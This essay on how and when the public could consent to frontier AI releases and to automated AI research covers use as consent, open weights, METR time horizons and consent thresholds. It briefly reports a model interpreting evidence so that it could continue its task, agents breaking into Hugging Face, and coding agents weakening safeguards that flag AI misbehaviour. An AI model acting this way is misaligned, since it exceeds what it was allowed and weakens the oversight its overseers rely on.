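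By September Anthropic had changed its mind about Mythos 5. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence that it had received during the incident, out of context. The copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task, and that it seemed to be an outlier for this behaviour and for recklessness. The company's checks before release had not indicated a problem this severe.

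Anyone who had agreed to the release in June would have relied on an assessment that the company substantially revised within three months. Under FAO's guidance, new information on this scale would be a strong reason to ask for consent again. A consent rule for releases would need to specify who monitors for such information, because the developer usually finds it first and has the most to lose from a second decision.

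### Use as consent

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing their systems "without our permission or consent". A common reply is that people consented by using them.

The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected this reply in Vox in 2024. Samuel argued that many users know little about the downsides of these systems, such as the energy use that has led Google and Microsoft to retreat from their climate pledges, and that others adopt a technology because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel gave the example of staying on the social network X only because it seemed important for a journalist's job. Freely choosing a particular AI product also doesn't mean agreeing to the larger project of building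 AI that surpasses humans.

The point about ignorance is true but easy to overstate. People often agree to things they only partly understand, and someone who has used ChatGPT every day for three years knows a good deal about its strengths and mistakes. But daily use teaches them much less about what happens outside the conversation, including what the company intends to build next.

Pressure to adopt may lead everyone to use a technology that they would all prefer not to exist. In an invented example, a translator earns 100 a week when nobody uses AI. If only she uses it, she works faster and earns 120. If everyone uses it, prices fall and she earns 80, but if everyone except her uses it, she earns 60. Whatever the others do, she earns 20 more by using AI. All the translators therefore adopt it, and each earns 80 instead of 100. Customers gain from cheaper translation, so the technology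 may still be worth having overall. But anyone who measured support by usage would count every translator as a supporter.

Samuel's distinction between the product and the larger project is the most important of the three objections. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, observes that consent has "a subject, scope and duration", and that lending someone a car for an errand does not authorise every journey. A person who accepts ChatGPT's terms of service consents to an account with certain rules, but is not asked whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model. A person can happily use a chatbot and still oppose superintelligence, as many respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll may have done.

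Treating use as consent also leaves out everyone who does not use ChatGPT. Its 1.2 billion weekly users are about one in seven of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Even if every user had knowingly agreed to all of OpenAI's plans, the other six in seven people would have had no say. Hugging Face would have suffered the break-in whether or not anyone there used ChatGPT.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) goes further in claiming that people inside these systems have "no exit and no voice". That is too strong for an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber, who can cancel. It better describes an employee whose manager requires AI use or a job applicant screened by AI.

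High usage is still good evidence that people value the product. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) infers from the growth in use that "an awful lot of people would be disappointed" if the companies disappeared. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) attributes the boom to the investment decisions of concentrated capital, which has spent $1 trillion, rather than to consumer demand. Its title is hard to reconcile with 1.2 billion users. But companies have to commit money to the next model before anyone can use it, so demand for today's chatbot cannot show that the public wants its successor.

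### Judging a technology by trying it

A better argument for early release than implied consent is that people need to use a technology before they can judge it. Few people in October 2022 could have said whether they wanted a chatbot that would draft letters and explain tax forms, and a written description would not have helped them much.

OpenAI's release policy has been part of this dispute. Its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused the company in 2025 of rewriting the history of GPT-2's staged release. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought a new OpenAI post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters for anyone who wants to learn by using, because if release is the default, critics have to prove that a model is dangerous before they have had a proper chance to examine it.

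A company could provide the necessary experience without releasing a model to everybody. It could let several thousand volunteers use the model for a few months and publish what happened, which would give the rest of the public better information than advertising. Such a trial would miss effects that appear only with mass use. For example, schools could not have learned from a few volunteers how homework would change once nearly every pupil had a chatbot. People have to decide about such effects with incomplete evidence, or agree to a wider release for a fixed period and then decide whether to continue.

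Supporters also point out that inventors have not usually asked the public first, and that nobody voted on the printing press, the telegraph or electricity. Samuel answers that consulting a large population was hardly possible before mass communication, and that these inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. Governments did negotiate international controls on technologies that might, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

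The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helps Samuel's case less than it first appears to. It opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the United States had built and used the bomb, so it is a precedent for controlling a dangerous technology late, and for governments deciding on the public's behalf. Still, past practice is weak support for releasing first. Drug companies once sold new medicines without showing that they worked, but most countries now require trials and approval before sale.

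### Switching off a hosted model

If people are to try a model and decide afterwards, they must be able to withdraw it. How fully they can do so depends on whether the company runs the model on its own computers or has published its parameters (weights).

A company can stop a hosted model within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

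Neither the users nor the wider public made this decision, just as the village of Souroukoudingan did not decide to end the mosquito project. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the US government stepped in twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

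The suspension was disruptive, but the model was only three days old and Anthropic's older models were still running, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. After two years, hospitals and software companies might have built their work around the model, and a fair official would have to weigh the harm of removing it. A right to withdraw consent therefore loses some of its force as people come to depend on a model. The exit terms that FAO recommends could slow this loss, for example by requiring the developer to keep an older model available.

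After switching off the service, the developer still has its own copy of the model and may go on using it internally. Competitors may also have trained their models on the hosted model's answers, and Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

### Published weights

When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several other models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. One was Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a series whose weights its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes for download. The US government could have told American companies to stop offering Kimi as a service, but nobody could have switched off the copies on people's own machines. The owners of those copies could also have trained them to ignore any safeguards they came with.

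Some people regard this permanence as an advantage. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against control by a few companies and governments. A government order had just cut off Fable 5's users from their model for nearly three weeks, which nobody could do to people running a downloaded model. Hugging Face had also used open-source models to investigate the break-in. On the day Zuckerberg set out this view, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition for international tools to slow AI development if it begins to escape human control. Such tools could delay the next model, but they would not retrieve one already downloaded.

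Publishing a model's weights is therefore closer to releasing a gene drive than to launching a website. People can still refuse to use the model, and a government can punish misuse, but nobody can undo the release. Consent to a hosted service should not count as consent to publishing the same model's weights.

A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for several months, report what went wrong, and then ask separately whether to publish the weights. People would gain the experience that early release is supposed to provide while they could still refuse publication, which is permanent. The delay would achieve much less if another developer had already published an equally capable model. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities used in the Hugging Face break-in.

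## Automated AI research: where the decisive point lies when capability grows gradually

A rule that required consent only at release would not cover a company's use of a model for its own research. OpenAI has made such use a public goal. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It did not link this to a particular model or experiment, so outsiders cannot tell on which day the company would have had to ask for consent.

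### From intern to researcher

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a "research intern" is an AI system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would do more of the work itself, under human supervision. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quotes Pachocki describing the eventual aim as "a whole research lab in a data center". Recursive self-improvement would occur if AI built better AI, which then did the same. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

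By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday. Before June, there had been fewer agent workdays than human ones. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

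The company's estimates of how often agents finished a research task without human help rose quickly during 2026.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and used an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It updated the method for the November figures. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increase may not be due to a change in ability alone. Success rates also depended heavily on the type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing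 the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI wrote in September that whether and how to proceed must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". It did not say who would make those choices or when. The timing is hard to settle because no obvious event separates an automated research intern from an automated researcher.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

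METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, roughly

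probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

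*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Progress has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the 3.6-month estimate, so either the pace has quickened recently or the old and new tasks are not quite comparable.

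The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with the logarithm of human time, so equal multiples are easier to compare in the range of today's horizons.

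METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and research often has neither. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons are far shorter on real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates in METR's units were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from another index of model performance, which adds some uncertainty, but OpenAI's table supports the general point. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on that work, far below 27 hours.

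For a rule about timing, how fast capability grows matters more than its level. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so their time horizon on real work seems to have more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have grown by a factor of 3.8. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability, and changes in what researchers delegated could explain some of the difference.

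### A tenfold change during one decision

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, during a twelve-month consent process. People who began considering a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish when the best models had a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

| Length of the consent process | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
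|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | About 1,000 times | 35 times |

If a vote on an AI model took about a month, as the village council votes in the Niyamgiri hills did, the model's description would not go badly out of date in that time. Target Malaria studied its second strain of mosquito indoors for three years before releasing it, and a forecast of AI progress over three years would be too unreliable to trust. Even at the slower historical rate, the time horizon would more than triple in one year.

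Better forecasting would help only a little. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even after the tests, people asked to approve the model could not have known its horizon with much precision.

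This mismatch arises only if development continues during the consent process, which the UN-REDD guidelines rule out. If OpenAI had to stop at the model it had described, people would approve the system they had discussed, but the process would delay development by a year. A developer that wanted to keep working would have to seek consent for the models it expected to have when the process ended, which nobody could yet test.

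### Small steps and the whole project

Even if decisions are quick, gradual progress creates a further problem, because a company could complete the whole project in steps that are each too small to need consent. Suppose a rule requires consent for any new version whose horizon is at least double that of the version before. If a company releases a new version every three months, each with 1.8 times the horizon of the last, it never has to ask for consent, even though the horizon has grown tenfold after four versions.

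Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then the last remaining grain must also be a heap, which is absurd. Some philosophers reply that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies, while others think that "heap" applies to a degree. Legislators usually set a cutoff without resolving the question, such as a voting age of 18, even though people mature gradually.

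AI companies have already passed one vague boundary in this way, the popular form of the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a person in conversation. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled finding it strange "how much daily life just kept going" when it passed this milestone.

Gradual gains in capability can still have sudden effects. Suppose agents do a fraction f of research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, and so does going from 90% to 95%, which raises it from 10 to 20 times the original speed. This simple model leaves out shortages of computing power, which OpenAI expects may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. But it suggests that the last few steps towards an automated researcher could matter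 far more than the earlier ones, so a request for consent should come well before those last steps.

Environmental lawyers have dealt with developers who divide a large project into small ones. Ireland once exempted peat extraction from environmental assessment on sites below a certain size. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country cannot set size limits that ignore the combined effect of several projects. In *Commission v Spain* (2004), the same court refused to let Spain avoid an assessment by treating a 13-kilometre section of a much longer railway as a local scheme. Applying this reasoning to AI would mean comparing each model with the last one that people agreed to, instead of with the previous version. The company in the example would then have to ask for consent at its second new version, when the horizon had grown 3.2 times.

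American law offers less help. Courts there have often asked whether part of a project has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth building by itself. A coding agent would be, because customers pay for it, so each step towards an automated researcher could count as a separate project. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court also held that an agency approving a railway to carry oil did not have to assess the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. A consent rule for AI would therefore have to consider the steps' common purpose, which OpenAI has stated publicly, as well as whether each step is useful by itself.

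### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know the harmful effects, industry and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Refiners and carmakers had built their products around it before governments acted on its dangers.

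OpenAI's programme fits this pattern fairly well. In October 2025 the public could know the company's two target dates, but not that agents would break into Hugging Face the following July or that two internal coding agents would weaken safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the weakened safeguards a year after the livestream, and by then its staff relied on agents. EconoTimes reported that, in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep them. These are stated preferences inside one company, but they suggest that a refusal in late 2026 would have met much more resistance than one in 2025.

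Collingridge favoured choices that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, as he did not think better prediction could solve the problem. FPIC's renewal rule serves a similar purpose, but it may not be enough alone because of sunk costs.

### Five possible points of consent

No published work seems to apply the FPIC timing rule to automated AI research, so the tests below are inferred from OpenAI's case. Each date is when a rule would first have required a request for consent if it had been in force.

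| Point of consent | Who could observe it | How a developer could avoid it | First trigger in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared aim | Everyone, once the company announces it | State a vaguer aim, or none | October 2025 |
| The first costly commitment | The company, its suppliers and lenders | Buy computing power for general use | January 2025, if the Stargate plan counts |
| A measured capability level | The company, then outside testers | Test late or weakly | August 2026 for hacking, September for the intern |
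| The first irreversible step | Often nobody until afterwards | Keep each step formally reversible | No clear case by December 2026 |
| Material change since the last consent | Whoever monitors the agreement | Compare each model only with its predecessor | Early 2026, if people had agreed in October 2025 and a doubling counted |

Seeking consent when OpenAI declared its aim would have given the public the most influence. OpenAI named a goal and a date 29 months ahead, so a request in October 2025 could have covered the whole programme before agents did most of the work. But people would have had very little evidence on which to decide. As with SCoPEx, this approach would penalise openness, and OpenAI might not have announced a date if doing so had required it to stop and ask for consent. Investigators could partly address this by treating internal plans and budgets as evidence of an aim,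 but they would need access to them.

Spending is easier to trace than intentions but harder to connect to a particular project. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre plan in January 2025, nine months before the livestream. Because OpenAI can also use that computing power for ChatGPT, a request for consent at that point would have been about AI in general.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power it allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power will move to other uses when new controls arrive. A company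 refused permission for one project could likewise switch its chips to another that would advance the same goal.

The restrictions on Astra also show that a capability level can act as a trigger. OpenAI imposed them because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A consent rule would likewise need to take effect on early evidence, before there is certainty, but in this case OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response.

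OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for automated research into their safety frameworks, but none of these frameworks provides for asking the public. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines a "high" level as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "critical" level is a superhuman research agent, or AI that lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI said that at the critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy has a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level at which AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves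 AI.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's intern reached the "high" level. An intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the definition of "high" depends on the overall benefit to researchers, who were willing to give up a lot to keep their agents. In its September post, OpenAI declared the intern goal met but mentioned the framework only in connection with hacking. The "critical" level was probably still some way off. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. That estimate is for a different company and uses a different baseline, but it is well short of a fivefold increase.

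Outsiders would struggle to check such levels. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, its tests take at least a week or two, and it does not cover every model. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its November assessment. OpenAI has proposed legally requiring companies to track progress towards recursive self-improvement in public, which would make a capability trigger much more practical.

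Irreversibility is a better test for gene drives than for AI research, because a company can delete a model or stop using it. OpenAI cannot undo its August 2025 publication of the weights of gpt-oss, a family of open models, but that was a separate release that came before it announced the research goals. The Hugging Face break-in also had irreversible effects, but OpenAI did not plan it and so could not have asked for consent beforehand. The point at which people can no longer stop automated research might also be unplanned and visible only in hindsight. Irreversibility is therefore useful as an absolute limit on deliberate acts such as publishing weights, but much less useful for deciding when to ask for consent to the research programme.

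A rule requiring new consent after each material change would have been the most demanding. If the public had agreed in October 2025 and each doubling of the horizon counted as material, METR's rate implies three further requests by December 2026. Other events might also have qualified, including the break-in and the summer when agents began to work more hours than people. But nobody asked for the first consent, so there was none to renew. Of the other four options, the declared aim is the best starting point for this rule because it comes early and identifies the project.

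### Sudden jumps, rivals and repeated refusals

Any rule based on measured steps could fail if progress jumps. METR notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that, in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A twelve-month consent process that began in December 2026 might end after such a system had arrived.

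Past progress has been smoother. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps by August 2025. This evidence is reassuring about ordinary scaling, but it predates most of the automation at OpenAI, so it cannot rule out a jump caused by AI doing the research. The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and a consent process that paused the work would be such a slowdown. The possibility of a jump is a reason to set capability limits well below the level that worries people and to test a model several times during training.

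Competition is a harder problem. If OpenAI stopped for a year and its rivals continued at METR's rate, their systems' time horizons would end up about ten times longer than those of OpenAI's systems. After refusing OpenAI's system, the public might still get a similar one from another company. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows for this pressure by letting the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

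Short pauses by one company seem possible. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules. But two weeks is a small fraction of a year, and a consent rule that bound only the most willing company would mostly help its competitors. The rule would have to cover every developer near the frontier, probably through national laws and an agreement between the United States and China. Until then, a consent process would need to be short or allow some work to continue within limits.

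The third worry is that asking repeatedly would amount to a ban. If each request has a 90% chance of approval and the answers are independent, the chance that ten requests are all approved is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so even a public that broadly supported the project would probably stop it at some point. Real answers are not independent, because people who approve of one step will often approve of the next. A refusal at the seventh request would also leave the first six models in use. Still, the calculation is a good reason to ask about a few large increases in capability rather than every new version.

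Repeated requests can also wear down opponents. A company with a 30% chance of approval on each request has an 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts. A fair rule would therefore stop the company from repeating a refused request without important new information, and stop the public from reopening a valid agreement before it expires unless something material has changed.

### One early decision, or consent up to a limit

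A single early decision lets people refuse while refusing is still easy, lets companies know what is allowed, and avoids a vote every few months. An early refusal is also unambiguous for a goal such as superintelligence, but an early acceptance is much less useful. Anyone who had agreed in October 2025 to "an automated researcher by March 2028" would have approved a system that nobody could yet describe.

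Under standing consent, people would agree to development up to stated limits, and the agreement would lapse when a model reached a limit or a fixed period ended. FAO's advice to settle in advance what would restart the consent process lends some support to this approach.

Suppose the public agreed in December 2026 to the use of research agents with horizons of up to 100 hours. If the best models started at 27 hours and their horizons doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's rate, they would reach the limit in 3.6 × log₂(100/27), or 6.8 months. If the next decision took a year and the company applied at once, it would wait at the limit for about five months. If it first spent three months gathering evidence about the newer models, it would wait about eight months, but the public would know more. A standing agreement therefore lets people choose how much delay to accept in return for better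 information, though it does not escape Collingridge's dilemma.

The limit would need a wide margin because, with an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, a model measured at 100 hours might really be at 43 or 230. At METR's rate, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress. Inspectors would also have to test models that the company uses only internally.

A horizon limit would miss part of what people might want to control, because METR's main measure covers tasks that someone has already defined. At OpenAI in August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people chose what to research. An agreement could require that people keep making this choice, and that the company request consent again before agents set research priorities or approve training runs. A company could gradually weaken this condition, too, if its managers began to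 approve whatever the agents proposed. Inspectors could check for this by recording how often managers reject or change a proposal, although a low rate might also mean the proposals were good.
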